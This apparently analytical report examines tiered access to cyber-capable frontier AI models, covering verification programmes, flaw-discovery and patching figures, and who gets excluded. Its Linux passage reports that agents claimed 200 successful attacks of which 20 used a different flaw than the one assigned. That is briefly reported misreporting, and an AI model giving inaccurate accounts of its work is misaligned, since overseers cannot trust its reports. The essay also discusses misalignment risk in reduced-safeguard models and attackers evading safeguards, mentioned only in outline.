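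Blue approval also covers less of what OpenAI sells than it once did. According to OpenAI, it reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Red. A researcher who joined Blue in August could use the company's leading public model with fewer refusals, but by late November the same approval did not reduce refusals on the leading model at that time. Even among Red users, access differs, because GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval.

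OpenAI has a life sciences model called GPT-Rosalind. It also has a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use biology while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety, security and intended use. Researchers request an application through their OpenAI account representative, which is an obstacle for anyone without a representative.

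### Google's early access

Google's approach has been closer to a staggered release, in which some users get a model before others. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, and TecAdmin dates the release to 13 October. Cyber defenders got a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most capable reasoning model, in late October, and the model became generally available on 10 November.

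A queue is easier to justify to the people who have to wait, because they get access within weeks without having to apply. But it also gives defenders a head start of only weeks. Since everyone eventually gets the model, the safeguards on the public version have to handle dangerous requests.

### Applying for a tier

In October Anthropic replaced the single level of its verification programme with three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out who may apply and what they must prove, and OpenAI does the same for Daybreak in less detail. The table shows the terms as of November.

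| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main conditions | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response and checking flaws, on models including Mythos 5.2 | Identity or business check; secure login; data retention | New application after seven days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing attacks | Proof of expertise; background checks; controlled devices | New application after seven days; the applicant keeps any lower tier it qualifies for |
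| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Testing of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Red Team controls and more; review in collaboration with the US government | Same as Red Team Access |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals on some general models | Identity or organisation check; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key | Another attempt if the system offers one; support staff can't override the result |
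| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on newer models as well; GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | Support staff can't override the result |

The lowest tier is fairly easy to reach. An individual shows Anthropic a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back in about two days. Anthropic's product page describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations, but the programme's terms also allow independent researchers and open-source maintainers to apply. In April, people in that position, such as Willison, had no way to get access.

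Red Team Access is harder to get, and qualifying to apply doesn't guarantee approval. A testing firm can qualify by showing one of several credentials, such as a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A small firm with no such credential must have been in business for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

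A hypothetical firm that opened eight months ago has two certified testers and good references but no credentials of its own. It can see which requirement it fails, and it may receive Defense Access in the meantime. It can reapply in a week, but it will still be too new. To qualify, it has to wait four months or get credit for finding a flaw, which is harder without the tools it is applying for. The rule may screen out fake companies, but it also favours established ones.

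Other criteria leave more to the company's judgement. In October Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risks that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant can correct a wrong address but can do little to dispute a judgement about its country's laws. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure and therefore hard to contest.

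Money doesn't guarantee entry to either programme. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase can't secure Daybreak access.

### Monitoring and the customer's own duties

AI companies approve an organisation, which then decides which of its employees get access. With Anthropic, the organisation's administrator assigns a tier to a workspace or a role. If a customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on by default, so an approved user still has to switch to the reduced ones.

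Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it keep their data. Automated systems flag suspicious activity for people to review. Some customers can't let a supplier keep their data, so Anthropic exempts certain organisations and plans a system that would run the checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI requires organisations to connect to GPT-6 Cyber from approved internet addresses.

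Both companies also restrict what customers do with their access. An approved security firm may use the model on its own systems, but needs separate permission to use it for clients. Otherwise the firm could resell access to people the developer had turned away. Anthropic now accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes OpenAI's partner programme for the same purpose.

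Monitoring is also partly about the model. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misuse and through misalignment, when a system pursues something its user didn't intend. It advises customers to run these models in isolated environments and to have risky actions reviewed before they are carried out. Vetting users doesn't address misalignment, because an honest tester can still lose control of the model.

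### Losing access

Both companies have widened access since April, but they can take it away. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Governments can also force it to restrict access, as the June export directive showed. When Anthropic first restored Mythos 5, only a set of US organisations got it back, with the government's approval.

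The right to apply again helps applicants who have new evidence, but it is weaker than an appeal because those who think the company misjudged the old evidence can only resubmit it and hope for a different answer. Anthropic may make an exception and allow appeals for identity checks, since *Identity verification on Claude* mentions that the company can look at an applicant's records "to review an appeal". Someone whose passport fails the check may have more recourse than someone whose work Anthropic considers unsuitable.

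OpenAI's process is harder to contest. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details about the checks behind it. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on the company's forum, one user described losing access in July 2026 because his paid plan had lapsed. He bought a new plan and tried several times to verify himself again, but got neither an approval nor a clear refusal. The removal email had told him to contact support if he thought there was an error, but support told him the result was outside its control. This is one user's account, but it fits the published rules.

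OpenAI has also admitted that it mistakenly removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked affected users who received its email to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

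## Whether early access for defenders makes everyone safer

A hospital may benefit from AI companies' early-access programmes even if it isn't part of one. Suppose the firm that makes the hospital's record-keeping software gets a powerful model six months before criminals have anything comparable. The firm finds flaws in its code, repairs them and sends out an update. If the hospital installs the update, criminals who later get a similar model can't use those flaws against it.

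The hospital might do worse if everyone got the model on the same day, because fixing flaws usually takes longer than exploiting them. A criminal needs only one flaw that works, while the software firm has to find as many as it can, write a fix for each, check that the fixes don't break anything else, and get them to its customers. Early access gives the firm time to do this before criminals get the model, so unequal access can protect the people it leaves out.

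Project Glasswing offers a real example. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked entirely legitimate. The library now has a patch, and every owner of those devices is safer once it reaches them, even though hardly any of them could have joined Glasswing.

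### A formula for the head start

How much the excluded gain depends on how far this process gets before attackers catch up:

*Flaws left open = discoverable flaws × (1 − share found by defenders × share of those patched in time)*

A flaw is discoverable if a model of this strength can find it. A patch is in time if it is running on the user's machines before attackers have a comparable model.

Suppose a well-staffed firm and a small hospital use the same software, which has 100 discoverable flaws. The software's maker gets the model six months before anyone else and finds 80 of the flaws in that time. The firm installs 90% of the patches in time. The hospital installs only 25%, because it has one overworked technician and machines it can't easily switch off.

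If the head start were half as long, the maker would still find 70 flaws, because the easy ones turn up first, but the patches would arrive closer to the deadline. The firm would install 70% of them in time and the hospital 10%. All these numbers are invented.

| User and head start | Share found | Share patched in time | Flaws left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, six months | 80% | 90% | 28 |
| Hospital, six months | 80% | 25% | 80 |
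| Firm, three months | 70% | 70% | 51 |
| Hospital, three months | 70% | 10% | 93 |

Without a head start, the firm and the hospital would each have 100 open flaws. With the full head start, the firm closes 72 of its flaws and the hospital closes 20 of its own. Halving the head start would reduce the firm's benefit by about a third and the hospital's by about two thirds, because the hospital does most of its patching late in that period.

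The share of flaws fixed in time is the share the maker finds multiplied by the share of those the hospital patches in time, so slow patching limits the value of better searching. If the maker found all 100 flaws but the hospital still patched only a quarter of them in time, 75 would remain open after six months. If the maker found 80 and the hospital patched half of them in time, 60 would remain open.

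Counting flaws may also exaggerate the benefit, because an intruder may need only one. Suppose each open flaw independently gives an attacker a 2% chance of getting in. With 100 open flaws, the attacker has an 87% chance of success. The six-month head start lowers that to 43% for the firm, which has 28 flaws left, but only to 80% for the hospital, which has 80 left.

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

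Anthropic announced that its first 50 or so partners had found 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. It is withholding most of the details until users have had time to update. Anthropic did not give a total for how many flaws the partners had fixed, but it reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

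There is more evidence about open-source software, because Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself and had some of the results checked. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms working with Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 of those (91%) were real, but found that the model had often overstated their severity. Only 1,094 of the 1,752 (62%) deserved a high or critical rating.

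Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and these maintainers had patched 75. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the fix. Many were overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

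Later figures make the first explanation less convincing. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) preserves the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic's (2026) dashboard gives the November totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |
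| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix, so the true figure could be higher, and maintainers may reasonably leave some minor flaws unpatched. But the known backlog tripled in just over five months, which suggests that maintainers can't keep up.

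VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, independently examined Anthropic's records. It found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, and noted that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked findings at their request. It has its other findings checked before reporting them, which spares maintainers false alarms but uses up part of defenders' head start.

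### OpenAI's results on Firefox and Linux

In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla classified them as high severity, so the figure doesn't rest only on OpenAI's word. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead confirms that the model found serious flaws and helped his team fix them. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Mozilla has patched more than 60 of the flaws, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that it has patched all of them.

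Either way, Mozilla patched most of these flaws quickly. But it had already fixed hundreds of flaws with the help of earlier models, and a stronger model still found 81 more that were serious. The number of discoverable flaws therefore grows as models improve, and defenders may need a new head start with each generation. The total number of flaws may still be finite. GamingOnLinux (2026) reported that Mozilla was encouraged in April to have seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

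A hacking contest provides some of the best evidence that early repairs can stop an attack. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, where competitors demonstrate attacks they have prepared, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that competitors then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries.

OpenAI also tested its system on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how AI agents first chose the 7% of the code that mattered most for security and that an ordinary user could reach. Within 12 hours, a second group of agents had found 2,308 possible flaws. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them and then tried to write attacks. They ended up with 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take full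 control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million in computing credits, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 flaws with the same testing system.

When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws already had a patch in the main version of Linux. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were publicly reporting or discussing 299. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* puts the number of previously unknown flaws at 588, which equals 948 minus the 61 and the 299. If OpenAI calculated the figure that way, other people had independently found 38% of the flaws. Attackers could presumably have found some of them too, and some of the early patches may have had nothing to do with OpenAI's work.

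International Business Times also notes that independent verification of OpenAI's results is limited. OpenAI's own researchers review every attack before sending anything to the Linux maintainers, and this has caught mistakes. In an early run, agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned.

The maintainers show signs of catching up. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that "Fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", which he thought sounded "lovely if true".

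Repairs are faster, but supporters of early access can't yet point to a fall in attacks. ITPro cites figures from Google's threat intelligence group showing that monthly disclosures of flaws more than doubled between January and October 2026, and that the number of flaws attackers exploited followed a similar trend. Attacks might have risen even more without early access for defenders, so these figures don't show that the policy has failed.

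### How long the head start lasts

One way to measure the head start is to see how soon another company matches the restricted model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

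On 30 April AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out on 13 May that GPT-5.5 was generally available, so the public had a comparable model within about five weeks.

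AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before. Anthropic's model may therefore have been somewhat better, but ten attempts per model are too few to be confident. If the two models were equally good at the 32-step attack, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

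These results measure skill under favourable conditions. No one defended the simulated networks, and the model started with access to them. AISI also doesn't state in either post whether the models' safeguards were switched on, which matters because an ordinary GPT-5.5 customer who asks for help with an attack may get a refusal. A public model's most dangerous abilities can therefore remain hard for most attackers to use, so defenders' head start over those attackers may be longer than five weeks.

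Attackers who can't get past a model's safeguards or steal its weights have to wait for an open model whose safeguards they can remove. Mozilla put this lag at just over four months, and 80,000 Hours put it at six and a half for the best Chinese models. In June, *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) put it at about eight months, based on past trends. Counting from 7 April, open models would match Mythos Preview in mid-August, late October or early December 2026. These estimates aren't specific to hacking, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

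The head start is therefore several months against an attacker who depends on open weights, but perhaps only weeks against one who can get around a public model's safeguards. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within either period. But that average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, and most of the reported flaws had not yet been patched.

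### Schneier's objection

Schneier thinks restrictions achieve little because other models will soon match the restricted ones. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* quotes him in The Guardian: "At best, any ban only serves to delay the problem for a short while." He assumes that rival frontier models are no more than a few months behind and open models less than a year. He also thinks that better harnesses, the software that directs a model's work, can give weaker models similar abilities.

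Supporters of selective access can agree with most of this, because they want delay. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the 2025 report that proposed differential access, compare restricted access to a quarantine. Lockdowns gave people time to make and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Similarly, a few months may be enough to repair much of the software that everyone depends on.

This is a good reply when defenders have the model during the delay, but Schneier was writing about the June shutdown of Fable 5, which cut off every customer. In the formula, a delay helps only if it increases the share of flaws that defenders find or patch. When a shutdown cuts off defenders as well as attackers, defenders have time to install patches they already have, but they can't use the model to look for more flaws.

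Even defenders who get early access may waste the time it gives them. Ee and Kraprayoon cite China's experience with Covid-19 as an example. Strict controls kept the virus out for two years, but China's vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon also acknowledge that restricted access delays useful innovations and makes it harder for outsiders to check developers' claims about their models.

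### Why access may not become defence

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but it hasn't made them easier to fix to the same degree. Maintainers have to confirm that a flaw is real, write a fix and test it. A bad fix can do great damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

AI can also write patches, but the evidence on their quality is mixed. In research by the security company 1Password, AI-written patches fully fixed a flaw without materially changing how the program behaved in only 26.0% of attempts, and fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour in another 20.1% (The Hacker News, 2026). But Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer who had been sceptical, called some AI-written patches "pretty good". Anthropic says many Glasswing partners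 now use the model to write patches as well as to find flaws.

Organisations can move faster when they repair their own code, because they don't have to wait for a volunteer in another organisation to read a report. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview. For these customers, having the staff and authority to make repairs may have mattered more than the strength of the model.

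Publishing a patch can also endanger people who don't install it, because anyone can work out the flaw from the change. Help Net Security's *Linux developers weigh emergency “killswitch” for vulnerable kernel functions* (2026) describes a case from May 2026. A researcher had privately reported two related flaws, which he called Dirty Frag, and the Linux developers were preparing fixes. One fix appeared in the public code on 5 May. Another researcher, who didn't know about the agreement to keep the flaws secret, used that fix to build a working attack and published it. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* notes that he hadn't used AI to find the flaw, and that full patches weren't ready when the details came out.

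This weakens the claim that selective access protects those without it. The formula counts a flaw that the hospital hasn't patched as no worse than before, but a published patch may lead attackers to the flaw. In the six-month example, the hospital installs patches for 20 flaws but not for 60 others that also have patches. Fixing the 20 makes it safer, but attackers may now be more likely to exploit the other 60, especially since AI can help turn a patch into an attack.

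Ee and Kraprayoon call such places "trailing-edge organizations" and include hospitals, utilities and port authorities among them. Many invest little in security and struggle to compete with banks for skilled staff. They have managed until now partly because human attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes attacks cheap, even a small clinic may be worth attacking.

Defenders admitted to a programme may still not get the help they need. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Astra refused every task on a test of remote attacks when used with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Defenders who only want to repair software may still need a model to write attacks, because these help show which flaws to fix first. In OpenAI's Linux test, writing attacks narrowed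 1,724 reproducible flaws to the 948 that would give an intruder full control.

### Funding and staffing defenders

In September OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical assistance to organisations that can't afford its cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of critical services have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, with no cash. A water utility can use credits to look for flaws but not to pay a technician to install patches at night.

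For open-source software, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme in which professional engineers review the model's findings before maintainers see them, then help write the fixes. By August, OpenAI counted 858 findings across 41 projects, 263 finished patches and 143 that maintainers had accepted. Maintainers had accepted patches for 17% of the findings, compared with the 12% of reported flaws that Anthropic knew to be patched in November. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's may include findings it had not yet reported, but the difference is consistent with paid engineers speeding up repairs. Anthropic also supports an open-source foundation's work to help maintainers process reports.

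Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to go further and set up a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Governments would first decide whom to help, giving priority to services such as water and electricity and to software that many of them share. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools that these services can use, and test them on digital replicas before anyone connects them to real equipment. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that automatically detect and patch software flaws in hospitals.

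The programme would also send engineers to organisations that can't hire their own. Ee and Kraprayoon mention a proposal for a national service scheme, similar to AmeriCorps, to train these engineers and place them where they are needed. They suggest that banks, pension funds and other investors could help pay, since they would lose money if the software they depend on failed. For the hospital in the example, an engineer who doubled the share of patches installed in time would close another 20 flaws, while a model that found every flaw would close only five.

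## Who is left out among firms, researchers and countries

A hospital outside the early-access programmes can still benefit if its software supplier is in one. A security firm that competes with a member of such a programme may lose clients to that member, which has the better model. An independent researcher may be unable to do work that needs the restricted model, and a foreign government may decide who can use the model to protect another country's power grid.

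### How early access becomes a commercial advantage

Early access to a powerful model can give a firm an advantage that lasts much longer than the restriction on its rivals. Suppose two equally skilled security firms bid to test a bank's systems, and one of them has had a Mythos-class model for three months. That firm can show the bank flaws that its rival missed. It has also learned how to direct the model, built tools around it and collected results to show future clients. If the developer later gives the second firm access on the same terms, that firm still has to build its own tools and collect its own results. If the bank has already signed a three-year contract with the first firm, it won't be choosing a tester again soon.

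RUSI thinks that giving the US government early access to a model can help a company win government contracts and keep competitors out. Companies may therefore have commercial reasons to join a review that is officially voluntary.

A restriction can have these effects even if the developer cares only about safety. A developer that competes with its own customers poses a further danger. Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) notes that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 intake of Y Combinator, an American start-up programme, had built their business around AI. Nearly all depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These three suppliers also sell their own applications. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and competes with them through Claude Code.

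Ramzanali and Wheeler object when a supplier uses its control of the model to hold back a rival application, much as internet providers once slowed down competing video services. They don't mind suppliers building applications of their own.

### Windsurf and Cursor

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the start-up for $3 billion. Windsurf's coding tool ran partly on Claude. *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025) reports that the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf didn't get direct access to the new Claude 4 models either, although The American Bazaar (2025) reported that competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it from launch day.

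Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news of OpenAI's takeover of the company. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to focus on lasting partnerships.

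The shortage explains why some customers had to go without, but not why Windsurf was one of them. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity. The better explanation is that Anthropic cut Windsurf off largely because OpenAI was expected to buy it. Yet *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (van Klinken, 2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

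Windsurf quickly found other suppliers for the older Claude models. Its users could still use Claude Sonnet 4, but they had to arrange access through their own Anthropic accounts, which made Windsurf less convenient than its competitors.

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then.

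OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It says that Twitter, after Musk bought it, broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk has admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also felt more responsible for how customers used its models because the next one, Astra, would be more capable.

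Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", but said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and made access to models "a competitive instrument".

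OpenAI did not carry out the threat. It extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, will get the GPT-6 models, including Astra, with stronger protections on how it uses them and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and reports TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

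OpenAI's stated reason was better than Anthropic's, because a customer's record of broken contracts is more relevant to what it will do with a model than who might own it, although a supplier could reasonably worry that a rival would use its access to copy the model. OpenAI also explained itself publicly at the start and gave 76 days' notice. But its decision would have helped its own product, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision. If new contract terms were enough to solve the problem in December, cutting off Cursor may never have been necessary.

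Neither customer could appeal to an independent body. Cursor had time to negotiate and an owner with a lot to offer, advantages that a start-up with ten employees and five days' notice does not have.

### A review framework that few have read

Small developers have a different complaint about the US government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), the order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and rules out turning the review into a compulsory licence. The government finished the framework for the review by 1 August but did not publish it.

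The secrecy affects customers as well as developers. According to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, the framework was also supposed to determine which "trusted partners" outside the government get early access to the strongest models. Firms that hope to be chosen can't read what the government expects of them.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing in a letter described by Stan that secrecy favours the largest companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal. They had not seen the finished details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from that briefing.

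Semafor points out that a company outside the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part in the review. If it volunteers, it may delay a product by a month for an unnecessary review. If it doesn't, customers may think its model is less safe than a competitor's. A company that knows the criteria can avoid both mistakes and plan its release around the review.

A White House official said the administration was working with many more companies than the three best-known laboratories, and the criteria would go to the developers and researchers who needed them. A developer that knew exactly how the government measures hacking ability could train its model to score just below the threshold, but that is no reason to hide what a trusted partner has to prove.

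The framework may also affect fewer small developers than its critics fear. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that it will exempt cheaper open models. The exemption doesn't help small companies with closed models, and developers of open models still need to know where it ends. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

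### Researchers and small developers

By November 2026, independent researchers could apply for the lowest tiers of special access at Anthropic and OpenAI, but an expert working alone still had to join or start a firm to reach the higher ones. Flaws she would have found may stay unfixed for longer while she waits to qualify.

RUSI reports that some security researchers who are given access to a model don't understand what type of access they have or how freely they can probe it.

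Biologists have similar problems. In April, OpenAI announced its life sciences model GPT-Rosalind but offered it only to selected "trusted" users. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), Digital Rights Foundation asks who decides which users are legitimate, and how researchers outside Western institutions will get fair treatment. Researchers apply to OpenAI's biology programme through an account representative, and a well-funded American laboratory is more likely to have one than a university in Lahore.

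Developers have good reasons to prefer institutions to individuals. An institution can discipline its staff, control the computers they use and answer for them in court. It also has more to lose if the developer cuts off its access. Vetting institutions also takes less work per user. Anthropic's Red Team tier allows up to 75 users per organisation, so a thousand approvals could cover as many as 75,000 people, compared with a thousand if each person were approved individually.

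When access is granted through institutions, employers choose most of the users. A junior employee of a large firm may get a model that a much better independent researcher can't. Large firms aren't always competent either. CrowdStrike would presumably pass any test of institutional standing, yet its faulty update disrupted airports in 2024. Belonging to an institution is a fairly good sign that someone has secure equipment and is accountable, but it is a poor measure of skill.

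A developer could let vetted researchers who lack adequate security of their own work on monitored machines that it or a university controls. This would cost more per person than approving a company, but it would let researchers qualify on their own record.

Small developers can also lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* reports an interview with Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up called Stems Labs. He said Claude Fable 5 had transformed his company, and that the model's withdrawal in June showed the risk of depending on one supplier. Making music has little to do with hacking power stations, but his company lost the model along with everyone else. The restriction failed the test of relevant grounds in his case, even if the government had a good reason to worry about others.

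In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Leicht expects many start-ups to get only limited products built on the best models. Unrestricted use would go to vetted companies, including a few start-ups that can afford lawyers and lobbyists. A limited product such as a code scanner can still be very useful for finding flaws, but its users can't test ideas that its designers didn't think of. Leicht believes people discover what AI is good for largely through such experiments, so restrictions could prevent useful inventions without anyone noticing.

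### Countries outside the United States

Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which is based on a report by Rest of World, says that roughly 40 firms and institutions initially got access to Mythos Preview. Most governments and central banks were not among them. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model by the end of April, but testing a model doesn't let a country's ministries or hospitals use it.

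Glasswing expanded on 2 June to include partners from more than 15 countries, but ten days later the export directive interrupted foreign access. US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Anthropic didn't list the new partners, so outsiders can't tell from its announcement which central banks or power companies joined.

RUSI says that gatekeeping leaves out every country except the United States. This fairly describes the directive but overstates the exclusion under Project Glasswing, which had foreign partners by June.

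The benefit of Glasswing's repairs to countries without access depends on what software they run. Developments Today warns that widely used commercial software may get patches quickly while customised or nationally developed systems fall behind. Repairs to Firefox won't fix software that a tax office wrote for itself, and an attacker with a comparable model can look for flaws in both. A country that builds its own systems to depend less on American companies may therefore gain less from those companies' early access.

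Leicht thinks the problem will get worse. He wrote *Cut Off* after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview but before the June order and directive. He argues that developers first give defenders early access for good reasons, and the government then sees that this serves national security and makes it a rule. Intelligence agencies have another motive, because they may know of secret flaws that they use for spying. They would want to know which of these a new model will expose, so they can exploit them before anyone publishes a patch. Once the government controls access, it may also use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

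Leicht also expects computing capacity to be scarce. Another copy of an ordinary program costs its maker almost nothing, so the maker wants to sell it everywhere. But every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could have served someone else, and a foreign customer may bring extra legal and security costs. Efficiency improvements make last year's capabilities cheap, but a country that needs to keep up with attackers needs the latest ones, and Leicht says frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive.

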